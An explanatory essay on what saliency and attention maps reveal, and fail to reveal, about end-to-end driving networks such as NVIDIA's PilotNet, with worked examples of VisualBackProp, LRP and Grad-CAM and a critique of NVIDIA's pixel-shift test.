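# What saliency and attention maps show about end-to-end driving networks, and what they miss

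## End-to-end driving networks and the maps drawn over their input

An end-to-end driving network is a neural network that turns sensor input into a driving output, such as a steering command or a planned path, with no hand-written rules in between. A conventional system instead uses a chain of separate programs to detect other vehicles, locate the car, plan a path, and turn the plan into steering and braking. When a car with a conventional system misbehaves, engineers can check the programs in turn to find the one that went wrong. An end-to-end network has few intermediate outputs for them to inspect. In *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) write that finding out why such a network misbehaves is difficult or even impossible.

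Saliency maps and attention maps are a popular way to try to make up for that loss. Both colour the camera image, or a diagram of the scene, according to how much each part is supposed to matter to the output. If a car brakes at a crossing and the map shows a bright patch over a pedestrian, most people will conclude that the car braked for the pedestrian. That conclusion assumes the patch marks a cue, which it may not. A cue here is anything in the input that changes the driving output when altered.

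### How PilotNet learned to steer

PilotNet, which a group at NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016, is a good starting point because it is small and does only one thing. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described the first version under its earlier name, DAVE-2. The network was trained to imitate what human drivers did in recorded situations. Cameras behind the windshield filmed the road while a person drove, and the steering was recorded at the same moments from the car's internal data network. By late March 2016 the group had about 72 hours of driving, some of it at night or in fog and snow. They kept only the stretches where the driver was staying in a lane, and they included extra frames of curves to remove a bias towards driving straight.

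Each training example pairs one image with one steering value, with no labels for lane markings or road edges. The network computes its own steering value from the image, and the training program squares the difference between the two values. The program then uses backpropagation to work out how each adjustable weight contributed to the error, and changes the weights to reduce the average squared difference.

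PilotNet has nine layers. The input image is in YUV format, with one plane for brightness and two for colour, and a normalization layer with fixed settings rescales its pixel values. Five convolutional layers follow. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input and computes a response at each location. The first three use 5×5 filters that move two steps at a time, so each roughly halves the width and height. The last two use 3×3 filters that move one step at a time. Three fully connected layers then reduce the result to a single number. The network has about 250,000 adjustable parameters.

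The designers roughly intended the convolutional layers to find the road and the fully connected layers to steer, but Bojarski and colleagues noted that end-to-end training leaves no clean break between the two. A map that draws on the convolutional layers alone may therefore miss part of how the network finds the road.

The network outputs 1/r, where r is the car's turning radius in metres. A right-hand bend with a radius of 50 m gives 1/50, or 0.02 per metre. The same bend to the left gives −0.02, and a gentle right-hand motorway curve with a radius of 1,000 m gives 0.001. On a straight road r is infinite, which no network can output, but 1/r is zero and changes smoothly as the car goes from a left turn to a right turn.

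The inverse radius also does not depend on the car. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, used the same output and gave an approximate conversion to the angle θ of the steering wheel:

θ = (1/r) × d × K × (1 + s × v²)

Here d is the distance between the front and rear wheels, K is the ratio of the steering wheel's turn to the road wheels' turn, and the bracket corrects for tyre slip, s, at speed v. Without slip, the steering wheel of a car with d = 2.8 m and K = 15 has to turn by 0.02 × 2.8 × 15 = 0.84 radians, about 48 degrees, on the 50 m bend. A van with the same steering ratio and d = 3.5 m needs about 60 degrees, although 1/r is 0.02 for both vehicles.

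Networks trained by imitation are prone to a problem called distribution shift. The human driver mostly stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do near the edge. Once the network makes a small error, the camera's view differs from those in training, and the next errors tend to be larger. To counter this, NVIDIA added training images that show the car off-centre or angled away from the direction of the road. Some came from the left and right cameras, and software produced the rest by shifting and rotating real frames. The label for each image is the steering that would return the car to its proper position and direction within two seconds.

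Shifting and rotating the training views both mattered. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early trial on a small wheeled robot whose network had trained only on shifted views. The robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off it. Once the training also included rotated views, the robot stayed on the path.

The altered images are imperfect, however. The software assumes that everything below the horizon lies on flat ground, so cars, poles and trees come out skewed. In 2016 the group did not consider this a major problem for training. By 2020 it had found networks that used the skew as an unintended steering cue. These networks scored well in a simulator that altered images in the same way, but drove less steadily on real roads.

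### Feature maps, saliency maps and attention weights

A feature map is the grid of responses that one filter produces over an image. In the 2016 paper, Bojarski and colleagues displayed the feature maps of PilotNet's first two convolutional layers for two photographs. The road's outline stood out in the maps for an unpaved road, while the maps for a patch of forest with no road contained mostly noise. The group concluded that the network had learned to detect useful road features with steering as its only training signal. The pictures support the claim that the road's outline is present in the early layers. They are weaker evidence that the outline affects steering, since later layers may not use what earlier ones compute.

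A layer has many feature maps, but people usually want a single image, such as a saliency map. This is a heat map over the input that a separate program computes after training. NVIDIA's method, VisualBackProp, averages the feature maps in each layer and multiplies the averages together, working from the deepest layer back to the input. Other methods estimate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. These are common elsewhere, but Tampuu and colleagues knew of no notable use of them in end-to-end driving by 2020. All these methods only read the network, so running them does not change how the car steers.

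Attention weights are different, because the network itself computes and uses them. In a simple version, the network gives each location i in the image a score s_i and turns the scores into weights:

α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The network gives each location a positive weight, and the weights add up to one. It multiplies the features at each location by that location's weight before passing them on, so changing the weights can change the steering. An attention map shows these weights drawn over the image or scene.

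This partly makes attention maps a better guide to what matters, because in the simple version a location with a weight near zero can pass on almost nothing. But a large weight only means that the location's features were passed on, and the layers that receive them may make little use of them. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) makes the same distinction for a more complex driving network. There, a weight measures how strongly information from an object flows into the network's internal representation of the output, which is separate from the object's causal effect on the output's value.

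### Drivers after PilotNet

PilotNet computed steering from one frame at a time. Kim and Canny's 2017 network adds a recurrent part, whose memory carries over from frame to frame and helps set the attention weights over the next image. Like the original PilotNet, it outputs 1/r, the inverse of the turning radius. By 2020, PilotNet produced a trajectory instead, partly because the same steering angle can lead to different paths on different cars and road surfaces.

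An object-level planner takes a list of objects as input, whereas PilotNet takes pixels. PlanT 2.0, the network in the study by Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, receives the position, heading and class of each road user near the ego vehicle (the car that the network controls), together with a road map seen from above, the speed limit and the route. It is a transformer, a type of network whose layers use attention to mix information between the items in a list. It outputs a path of 20 points one metre apart and eight further points spaced a quarter of a second apart, two of which set the planned speed. It learned from about 500,000 scenes in which a rule-based program drove. Such a planner is end-to-end only in the loose sense that Tampuu and colleagues adopt, which requires a network to make the main driving decisions but allows any form of input. Saliency and attention maps are much easier to test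 on such a planner, because an experimenter can delete one object from the list without changing anything else. PlanT 2.0 has no single attention map, because its eight layers each have eight sets of attention weights, and the map depends on how one combines these 64 sets.

Multi-camera planners again take pixels as input, and many more of them. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines three such planners, UniAD, GenAD and BridgeAD, which take images from six cameras and output a trajectory. A map for such a planner has to divide importance among six views and account for a sequence of future positions, rather than the single steering value that PilotNet output.

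The most recent kind, vision-language-action models such as AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1, generate written reasoning as well as a planned trajectory. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports cases in which the planned trajectory did not carry out the manoeuvre stated in the text, so the written reasoning needs testing as an explanation as much as a heat map does.

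### What people want from the maps

Engineers want saliency maps for debugging. Bojarski and colleagues (2020) observe that bugs in neural networks tend to go unnoticed, because a network with a mistake in its design or training data will often still drive, only less well than it should. They use saliency maps to help find such mistakes, and a monitor in their test car showed the map live. An earlier paper from the group, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017), gives a second purpose besides improving the system, which is to create trust that the system relies on the essential cues for safe steering.

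Passengers want that reassurance, though perhaps not on every trip. The user experiment in *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) found that the need for an explanation depends on the driving scenario and the passenger. Kim and Canny say that insurance companies and the police will also want to know what triggered a manoeuvre. According to the survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021), an explanation of what the vehicle observed and acted on can give investigators clues to the cause of an accident.

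A map can serve some of these purposes while being wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, separates two properties that people easily confuse. An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it is to a person, while its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. For a driving map, faithfulness comes down to how well the map matches what changes the steering or the speed.

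Suppose a car slows near a crossing and the map highlights a pedestrian on the kerb, but the network slowed because the car in front was close, and it would have slowed just as much if the pavement had been empty. The map is then plausible but unfaithful. The reverse can also happen. Shortly before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, the fencing and banners around the test course changed, and PilotNet stopped keeping to its lane until the team retrained it on more varied data. A map that highlighted a banner on that course might well have been correct, even though it would have looked absurd to a passenger.

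A plausible map can be enough to reassure people, but debugging and accident investigation need one that is also faithful to how the network made its decision. The language paper argues that where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. An investigator who would probably keep looking after seeing an odd map may stop at a believable one.

### Two ways to fail, and how to test for them

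A map can highlight something that has no effect on the driving, leave out something that does, or contain both errors. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez show a scene at an intersection where PlanT 2.0's attention scores highlight the vehicle directly ahead, which is leaving the intersection and has no real influence on the plan. The scores miss a vehicle that is crossing the ego vehicle's path and does influence the plan.

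Finding such errors requires changing the input and running the network again. Masking means blanking part of the image and measuring how the output changes. Blanking the highlighted regions tests whether the output depends on them, and blanking everything else tests whether they are enough to produce it. The method works on any camera network, but blank patches are unusual in the ordinary road scenes used for training, so some of the change may come from the patch itself rather than from the loss of what it covers.

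Counterfactual removal avoids the patch by re-running the network on the same scene with one object taken out. This is easy in a simulator or when the input is a list of objects, but hard with real photographs. The experimenter also has to decide how large a change in the output counts. PlanT 2.0's plan changes slightly even when the same objects are listed in a different order, so Lusvarghi and Gozalvez call an object relevant only if removing it changes the plan more than reordering does.

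Once the relevant objects are known, a map can be scored on recall and precision. Recall is the share of relevant objects that the map highlights, and it falls when the map misses causes. Precision is the share of highlighted objects that are relevant, and it falls when the map highlights objects that have no effect. Suppose eight road users surround the car, and removing them one at a time changes the plan only for a cyclist and a van. A map that highlights the van, a bus and a parked car has a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1/3. A map that highlights all eight has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/4, so neither figure means much without the other.

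Test results also depend on whether the network is driving. In open-loop testing, the network receives recorded data, and the experimenter scores its outputs, which don't control the car. In closed-loop testing, its outputs move the car, in a simulator or on a road, and so determine what the cameras see next. Results from the two kinds of test can differ. Tampuu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Codevilla and colleagues scored 45 driving networks both ways. The mean squared error on recorded data, which PilotNet's training minimizes, had a correlation of only 0.39 with the rate of successful drives. Mean absolute error had a stronger correlation, above 0.6.

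Tests of maps have the same limitation. Yang and colleagues worked entirely open-loop, and Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared plans for single frozen moments of a simulated drive. Such tests can show that an object changes the plan at that instant, but only a closed-loop run can show whether the network corrects a small steering change a few frames later or the change builds up until the car leaves its lane.

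## Maps computed from a steering network's activations

VisualBackProp builds a map from activations that the network has already computed to produce a steering value, and it requires no change to the input. Bojarski, Choromanska and colleagues (2016) wanted a debugging tool that could run live in a car, so they looked for a method that needed less computation than the network itself.

VisualBackProp uses the feature maps of deep layers to mask those of shallow layers, which are nearest the image. Shallow layers have fine resolution but respond to many things that have nothing to do with steering. The group's intuition is that deeper layers hold less of this irrelevant material, though their feature maps are much coarser. In the network the group trained for the paper, the image measures 640 by 135 pixels, while each feature map in the last convolutional layer is a single row of 17 values.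 Such a row can distinguish left from right, but any detail about height in the finished map has to come from shallower layers.

### VisualBackProp step by step

1. Run the network on the image as usual. Keep the feature maps that each convolutional layer outputs after its ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.
2. Average the feature maps within each layer, location by location, to get one map per layer.
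3. Scale the deepest average up to the size of the map before it. This step uses deconvolution, which spreads each value over the patch of locations that the layer's filter had covered, with every weight set to 1 and every bias to 0.
4. Multiply the result, location by location, by the average map of that shallower layer.
5. Scale the product up and multiply again, layer by layer, until the map has the size of the input image.
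6. Rescale the values so that they run from 0 to 1.

Suppose, in a one-dimensional example with invented numbers, that the deepest average is [0, 2] and the average before it is [3, 1, 0.5, 1]. The deepest layer's filter is two locations wide and moves two locations at a time. Deconvolution copies each deep value onto two locations, which gives [0, 0, 2, 2]. Multiplying by the earlier average gives [0, 0, 1, 2], and rescaling gives [0, 0, 0.5, 1]. The strongest response in the earlier average, the 3 at the far left, becomes 0 because the deepest layer had no response there.

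Repeated multiplication also exaggerates differences. Suppose one lane marking produces half the average activation of the other in each of PilotNet's five convolutional layers. Its brightness on the map will be roughly (1/2)^5, or 1/32, of the other's, which is too faint to see on a heat map. The steering might still depend on both markings. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) describes saliency maps in general as limited for driving because they highlight only the most prominent aspect of a scene, when several factors influence the decision.

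Small changes to VisualBackProp can greatly change the resulting map. In *Deep Steering*, Chi and Mu (2017) applied a variant to a steering network with a memory, adding the layer's average map back in after each multiplication. In the illustration, adding the shallow average gives [3, 1, 1.5, 3], so the far-left location that VisualBackProp erased is now one of the two brightest, even though the network and the image are the same.

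### What a bright pixel measures

Bojarski and colleagues also offer a mathematical justification, which they believed earlier visualization methods lacked. They treat the convolutional layers as a system of pipes. Each pixel sends its value into the first layer, and every connection multiplies what passes through it by a weight. Each neuron then passes on what it receives minus a fixed loss, its bias, or nothing if it receives less than the bias. A path is any chain of connections from a pixel to the last convolutional layer. Lemma 3 of the paper gives the contribution of a pixel X:

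φ(X) = v(X) × Σ_P Π_(e in P) [a_e / (a_e + b_e)] × w_e

Here v(X) is the pixel's value, the sum runs over all paths P that start at X, and the product runs over the connections e along a path. For each connection, w_e is the weight, while a_e and b_e are the activation and bias of the neuron the connection leads to. (The paper's Lemma 2 assigns a_e to the neuron the connection starts from, but the proof works only with the definition given here.) The fraction is the share of the incoming flow that remains after the loss.

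VisualBackProp computes something simpler, as Theorem 1 shows:

φ_VBP(X) = c × v(X) × Σ_P Π_(e in P) a_e

The constant c is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't affect the picture. Recovering the contribution in Lemma 3 would require multiplying the factor for each connection by w_e / (a_e + b_e). VisualBackProp leaves out this term, so it loses the weights and their signs.

Suppose two pixels, each with a value of 1, feed a single neuron through weights of 3 and −1, and the neuron has a bias of 1. The weighted inputs sum to 3 − 1 = 2, and subtracting the bias gives an activation of 2 − 1 = 1. According to Lemma 3, the pixels contribute 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5, which add up to the activation. According to Theorem 1, both pixels score c, so the map shows them as equally bright, although one raised the activation and the other lowered it.

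Bojarski and colleagues acknowledge the gap and point out that a modified program, which weights the activations as it copies them back, would compute the exact contribution. They found this version slower and saw no difference in the maps, so they presented the faster one. They also suggest that the two scores may rise and fall almost together, and they argue that the approximation is good for small filters because a pixel then has few paths to the last layer.

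The argument about small filters is not very convincing. In the two-pixel example, each pixel has only one path and the sign still disappears. In practice, there are also many paths. The first layer of the group's network has 32 filters of size 3×3 that move one pixel at a time, so a typical pixel connects to 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 neurons, and nine more convolutional layers follow. The lack of a visible difference between the two versions is better evidence, but it depends on comparing pictures by eye.

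A map of contributions also falls short of the usual purpose of such maps, which is to find what would make the car steer differently. Bojarski and colleagues deliberately avoid gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly, because a pixel can have a large gradient and contribute little. If an output is 5 × x and x is 0, for example, x contributes nothing but has a gradient of 5. Contribution is the right measure of what produced the present activations, but the gradient is a better measure of what would change the steering, at least for small changes to the image. A patch of bare asphalt may produce almost no activation, yet a box placed on it could change the steering a good deal.

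### The layers that VisualBackProp leaves out

Both formulas stop at the last convolutional layer, before PilotNet's three fully connected layers.

This example adds one such layer to the one-dimensional illustration. Each convolutional layer has a single filter, so its average is the feature map itself, and the steering output is a weighted sum of the two values in the deep map, [0, 2]. In the table, only the weight on the right-hand value changes.

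| Weight on left value | Weight on right value | Steering output (1/r) | VisualBackProp map |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02, a right-hand bend of 50 m radius | [0, 0, 0.5, 1] |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0, straight ahead | [0, 0, 0.5, 1] |
| −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02, a left-hand bend of 50 m radius | [0, 0, 0.5, 1] |

The steering goes from right to straight to left while the map stays the same. When the right-hand weight is 0, nothing in the right half of the image can affect the steering, but the map still marks that half as the part that matters.

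Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021), in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, object that because VisualBackProp ignores the fully connected layers, it is hard to say that the highlighted region is the one that contributes to the output.

A standard test for saliency methods leads to the same conclusion. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively or one layer at a time, and checking whether the map changes. The weights hold what the network has learned, so a map that is useful for debugging should be sensitive to them. VisualBackProp never reads the weights of the fully connected layers, so randomizing them cannot change its map. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf write in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) that a "method ignoring the last layer can not explain the network's prediction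 faithfully."

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the data, and that guided backpropagation, which had earlier failed, passes on purpose-built tasks. This weakens the case against methods whose maps happened to look alike on one set of images, but not against VisualBackProp, whose map is identical by construction.

Still, the omission probably does less harm in a trained network than in the table. During training, the steering error reaches the convolutional filters only through the fully connected weights, so the filters have learned from steering even though the map leaves those weights out. A strong response in the last convolutional layer is therefore likely to matter, though this doesn't establish how much or in which direction. Some strong responses may not matter at all, because a filter with no effect on the later layers stops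 learning from the steering error but can still respond to the image.

Kobayashi and Enomoto tried to fix VisualBackProp. They worked with an electric wheelchair that had to follow a rectangular course and halt at a stop sign. In its network, five convolutional layers reduce a 96×96 camera image to 128 feature maps of one value each, and three fully connected layers turn those values into joystick commands. VisualBackProp averages the 128 values into a single number, so the deepest convolutional layer of this network gives no information about location.

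Their version also carries back the features of the fully connected layers. If all the weights there were set to 1, every neuron in a layer would receive the same sum, because each connects to every neuron in the adjacent layer. They therefore set the largest tenth of the weights to 1 and the rest to 0. They also rescale the features in each layer to between 0 and 1, so that one extreme value cannot dominate the others.

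Kobayashi and Enomoto tried both changes on a frame with the stop sign in view. Rescaling sharpened the highlighted region. Including the fully connected layers blurred it slightly, but narrowed a highlight over a whole shelf to some objects at its upper right. With both changes, the map was brightest at the stop sign and weaker on those objects. They infer that the stop sign makes the wheelchair stop and that the objects keep it moving around the corner. They may well be right, but they infer this from the scene rather than the map, because weights of 1 and 0 also don't distinguish positive from negative effects.

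The same experiment also provides some evidence in favor of VisualBackProp. Kobayashi and Enomoto trained networks on 82 recorded drives, including two in which the driver deliberately zigzagged or failed to stop. A network trained normally crossed the stop line, and its VisualBackProp map still highlighted the shelf. One trained with a method designed to discount bad examples stopped at the line, and its map was brightest at the stop sign. So VisualBackProp can show a real difference between two networks, at least when their convolutional filters also differ.

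### Methods that start from the output

Other methods avoid the problem by starting from the steering output and working back through every layer. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced one of the best known, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP splits the output among the neurons that produced it, then splits each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, and continues down to the pixels. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that the shares in each layer add up to the output, and that a share can count for or against it.

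There are several rules for the split. A paper on tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, uses this one for the fully connected layer:

R_i = Σ_j [z_ij / (Σ_k z_kj + ε × sign(Σ_k z_kj))] × R_j

R_j is the share of neuron j, and z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to it, which is the activation of i times the weight of the connection. The constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero, but it also absorbs part of the share. If ε is negligible, the right-hand deep value in the table receives a share of 0.02, 0 or −0.02, depending on its weight, so LRP registers all the changes that VisualBackProp misses.

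Some variants of LRP lose this advantage. One popular rule passes back only positive contributions, so it multiplies together one matrix of non-negative numbers per layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix. A rank-one matrix turns every starting vector into the same pattern, changing only its scale, so the last layers barely affect the map.

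Sixt and colleagues confirmed this on image classifiers, using 200 photographs. With the affected methods, the map for the correct answer was almost identical to the map for a randomly chosen answer (similarity very close to 1). With other methods, the similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8. They did not test VisualBackProp, but it also multiplies only non-negative numbers, so its deeper layers may influence the map less than the intuition behind the method requires.

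The basic LRP rule keeps negative shares and does not have this fault. In a network built from ReLUs and ordinary linear layers, it amounts to multiplying each input by its gradient. This gives a signed measure of contribution, much closer to Lemma 3 than to VisualBackProp's map.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a method that uses gradients more directly. It computes the gradient of the output with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, and uses these gradients to weight the maps. The original version was for classifiers and similar networks. A physics paper, *Predicting the failure of two-dimensional silica glasses* (2022), adapts it to a network that outputs a single number, as a steering network does. The importance of filter k is the average gradient over its feature map:

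I_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂t/∂f_ij^k

Here t is the output, f_ij^k is the value of feature map k at location (i, j), and Z is the number of locations. The finished map is the sum of the feature maps, each multiplied by its importance. It is coarse because it has only the resolution of the last convolutional layer. For the network in the VisualBackProp paper, that would be a single row of 17 values.

Grad-CAM's averaging over locations suits classifiers, because an object's class doesn't depend on where it is in the image. It suits steering less well, because the same feature can require a left turn on one side of the image and a right turn on the other. With the table's weights of −0.01 and 0.01, the average gradient is zero and Grad-CAM's map is blank, although the right-hand response produces all of the steering. Grad-CAM for classifiers also commonly discards negative values at the end, which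 in a steering network would remove whatever steers the car left. Real networks have many filters, so their gradients would rarely cancel exactly, but both problems are worth checking for when applying Grad-CAM to steering. Sixt and colleagues note that Grad-CAM does not have the convergence fault, but they also cite work by Viering and colleagues, who changed its maps arbitrarily by slightly altering a network's architecture.

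Speed was a major reason NVIDIA preferred VisualBackProp. In the group's tests, it took 2.0 milliseconds, while LRP took 24.6. The Udacity driving videos that Chi and Mu used have 20 frames per second, or one every 50 milliseconds. At that rate, LRP would use about half the time available for each frame and VisualBackProp 4 percent. The difference matters in a car whose computer also has to steer, but hardly at all to an investigator studying an accident afterward.

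The speed comparison does not establish which map is more faithful. As evidence on that question, Bojarski and colleagues show maps of the same frames side by side. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) tested LRP more directly, by altering the highlighted regions of photographs and measuring the effect on a classifier. LRP did better than a gradient-based method and a deconvolution method. This result is only indirect evidence about driving maps, because VisualBackProp did not exist at the time and classifying photographs is a different task from steering.

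### What people saw in the maps

The early evidence for VisualBackProp was mostly that its maps looked right. For their main example, Bojarski and colleagues used recordings that the online education company Udacity had released. They kept centre-camera frames recorded at speeds above 5 metres per second, converted them to greyscale and cropped them. This left 190,000 images for training and 20,000 for testing, each paired with a steering-wheel angle.

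The group mapped the same frame at six points in training, from 0.1 epochs (passes through the training images) to the end of training at 32 epochs, and the highlights gradually settled on the lane markings. On test images, the trained network's maps also highlighted lane markings, but not horizontal lines across the road. In a frame with heavy shadows, the maps highlighted the lane markings only between the shadows. When the left marking ended from one frame to the next, the highlight moved to the right marking. In a sharp turn, the highlights fell on objects beside the road, and the predicted steering-wheel angle was wrong by 68.64 degrees. The group attributed this error to a shortage of sharp turns in the training data.

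The maps reflect something that the convolutional layers learned, since they changed over 32 epochs and left horizontal lines dark. A plain edge detector would give the same picture after every epoch and would mark horizontal lines too. The comparison matters because lane markings are among the strongest edges on a road, and *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) cites an earlier finding that an edge detector, which uses no information about the network, can produce pictures much like saliency maps.

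The frames in which the highlight moves from left to right are weaker evidence than Bojarski and colleagues suggest. They take the shift as a strong indication that the network uses the most relevant cue available at any time, but VisualBackProp rescales every map so that its brightest point is 1. If the left marking had a raw value of 10 and the right marking 2, the right one would appear at a brightness of 0.2. Once the left marking disappeared, the right one would rise to 1 without any change in the network's response to it. The steering error also barely changed, from −3.19 to −3.21 degrees. Rescaling may also explain the sharp turn, because some point in every map appears at full brightness even if the network responds weakly to the whole image.

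Sensible maps did not go with small errors either. In four frames whose maps clearly highlighted the lane markings, the errors ranged from 0.01 to 4.35 degrees. The error in the shadowed frame was only 0.83 degrees, although the group took that frame's map as a sign that the network needed more varied training data. The sharp turn is the only example with both an odd map and a very large error.

*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a second network that learns to predict PilotNet's steering error from VisualBackProp maps. The predictor could be a useful warning system even if the maps were unfaithful, because an unfamiliar scene can disturb the map and the steering separately. For the same reason, its success would not show that the highlighted objects caused the error.

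NVIDIA's maps of PilotNet itself are more varied. In Bojarski and colleagues' 2017 paper, the map for a road with lane markings highlights the lane lines and the bases of other cars, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. The map for a street without lane markings highlights the parked cars along the side, and the map for another road highlights the edge of the grass. The live monitor in the test car highlighted a construction vehicle half hidden at the roadside. As far as the group knew, PilotNet's training data included no such vehicle, particularly from that angle.

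The construction vehicle is the most interesting of these because it suggests that PilotNet's filters respond to unfamiliar obstacles as well as familiar ones. But the map doesn't show whether the network detected an obstacle or just a dark edge where the drivable road ends, and the same is true of the parked cars. Removing the construction vehicle from the image and running the network again would show whether it affected the steering at all.

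Chi and Mu found highlights on lane markings and nearby vehicles, and in one frame on the silhouette of a valley. The silhouette could be a useful hint about where the road goes, but it may be highlighted only because it is a strong edge. Shallow filters pick up such edges, and Chi and Mu's variant of the method adds the shallow maps back in. When they trained the network on images without the top 200 of 480 rows, which contain mostly sky, its steering error rose from 0.0652 to 0.1066 (root-mean-square error on standardized wheel angles). Something in those rows was evidently useful, possibly the silhouette.

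Researchers have continued to read maps in this way, sometimes to compare networks, including the small steering networks known as neural circuit policies. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) uses saliency maps to examine whether flipping the training images before fine-tuning helps a steering network adapt to Australian highways. It also mentions earlier work in which saliency maps suggested that some networks relied on background objects instead of lane boundaries.

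Inspecting a map is most useful for finding features that the network may be wrong to rely on. If a billboard is bright in the map, an engineer can test whether it affects the steering, and the test is worth running even if the map often turns out to be wrong. Inspection is much less useful for showing that a network relies on the right features. A cue that the network uses may be too dim to see after the several multiplications that produce the map, and the fully connected layers may not use a feature that looks bright and sensible.

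If people judge a map only by whether it looks right, almost no result can show that the method that produced it is faulty. When a map looks sensible, they tend to credit both the network and the method, and when it looks odd, they can blame the network. Sixt and colleagues give this as one reason why the faults of LRP's variants went unnoticed for so long, because nobody had a correct map to compare them with.

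One way to test saliency maps is to build a task in which the relevant part of each image is known. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, and checked whether the maps highlighted that object. The relevant part of a real road image isn't known in advance, so NVIDIA tested PilotNet's maps by shifting the highlighted pixels sideways and measuring how much the steering changed in response.

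## Shifting the highlighted pixels

Bojarski and colleagues noted in their 2016 paper on VisualBackProp that no standard measure existed for comparing visualization methods. Their 2017 paper added a test that measures steering. They reasoned that if the highlighted objects control the steering, moving them in the image should change it a lot, and moving everything else should change it very little.

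### The 2017 experiment

For each image, the group computed the VisualBackProp map and split the pixels into two classes. Class 1 started as every pixel where the map was brighter than a threshold. The group then dilated these regions, extending them outwards by 30 pixels, a distance they chose by experiment. They did this because values in the deeper feature maps depend on wide patches of the image, so the area that matters can be larger than the bright spot. Class 2 was the rest of the image.

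They then shifted sideways, in separate tests, Class 1 alone, Class 2 alone, and the whole image. Each time they ran PilotNet on the altered image and recorded the change in its output, 1/r. Their plot shows the median change over 200 images for each shift distance, with leftward shifts counted as negative.

Shifting Class 1 changed the steering in proportion to the distance shifted, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting Class 2 had a much smaller effect. The group concluded that VisualBackProp finds the most important regions for steering.

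The whole-image shift is a sensible basis for comparison because when a car's heading changes slightly, everything in the camera's view moves sideways by about the same amount. According to Bojarski and colleagues in 2020, NVIDIA had already used this fact to train its early robot. The software imitated a rotation by moving all the pixels left or right equally, and paired the shifted image with a steering correction. Early versions of PilotNet received an image with about 3.9 pixels per horizontal degree, so a shift of 4 pixels looks like a turn of about one degree. A network trained on such images should steer back more strongly as the shift grows.

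Shifting only Class 1 makes the highlighted regions look as they would if the car had turned, while the background stays the same. PilotNet's steering mostly followed the highlighted regions. This result supports the claim that, on a typical frame, PilotNet gets most of the information about sideways position that it uses to steer from the highlighted regions and their margins. It is much better evidence for that claim than a sensible-looking map, partly because the test runs the whole network, including the fully connected layers that VisualBackProp leaves out.

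The paper claims somewhat more than this. It describes the salient objects as correct and mentions bushes along the road and unusual vehicles among the features PilotNet has learned to recognize. But the experiment moved all the highlighted regions together. If PilotNet steered by lane markings alone, a map that also highlighted a bush and a construction vehicle would have produced the same plot.

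### How much of the image moved

The shift test does not penalize a map for highlighting too much. A map that marked every pixel would get a perfect result, because shifting Class 1 would be the same as shifting the whole image, and no background would remain. The test therefore measures recall but very little of precision. How impressive the result is depends on how much of the image Class 1 covered, and the paper reports neither this share nor the threshold.

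The highlighted area, once extended, may have covered a large share of the image. The 2020 report gives the input size of early versions as 209 by 65 pixels. At that size, extending a single bright pixel near the middle of the image by 30 pixels in every direction produces a 61-by-61 square, which covers 3,721 of the 13,585 pixels, or 27 percent. Three such squares side by side, perhaps for two lane markings and a car, would cover 82 percent. The group may have counted the 30 pixels on a larger version of the image, which would make the share much smaller.

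If the highlighted pixels (Class 1) cover a large share of the image, even a useless map could produce NVIDIA's result. In a network that draws equally on every part of the image, shifting any fraction of the pixels would produce the same fraction of the full steering change. If Class 1 covered 80 percent of the image, shifting it would produce 80 percent of the full change, and shifting the background would produce 20 percent. The plot would look much like the published one even if the regions had been chosen at random.

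The paper does not report the obvious control, which is to shift a random mask of equal area. Even that would be too weak a test, because a sideways shift changes the image only where brightness or colour varies from left to right. Moving a patch of even asphalt ten pixels across more asphalt changes almost nothing. Shifting any mask that selects edges will therefore tend to have a large effect, and shifting the remaining background a small one, whatever the network has learned.

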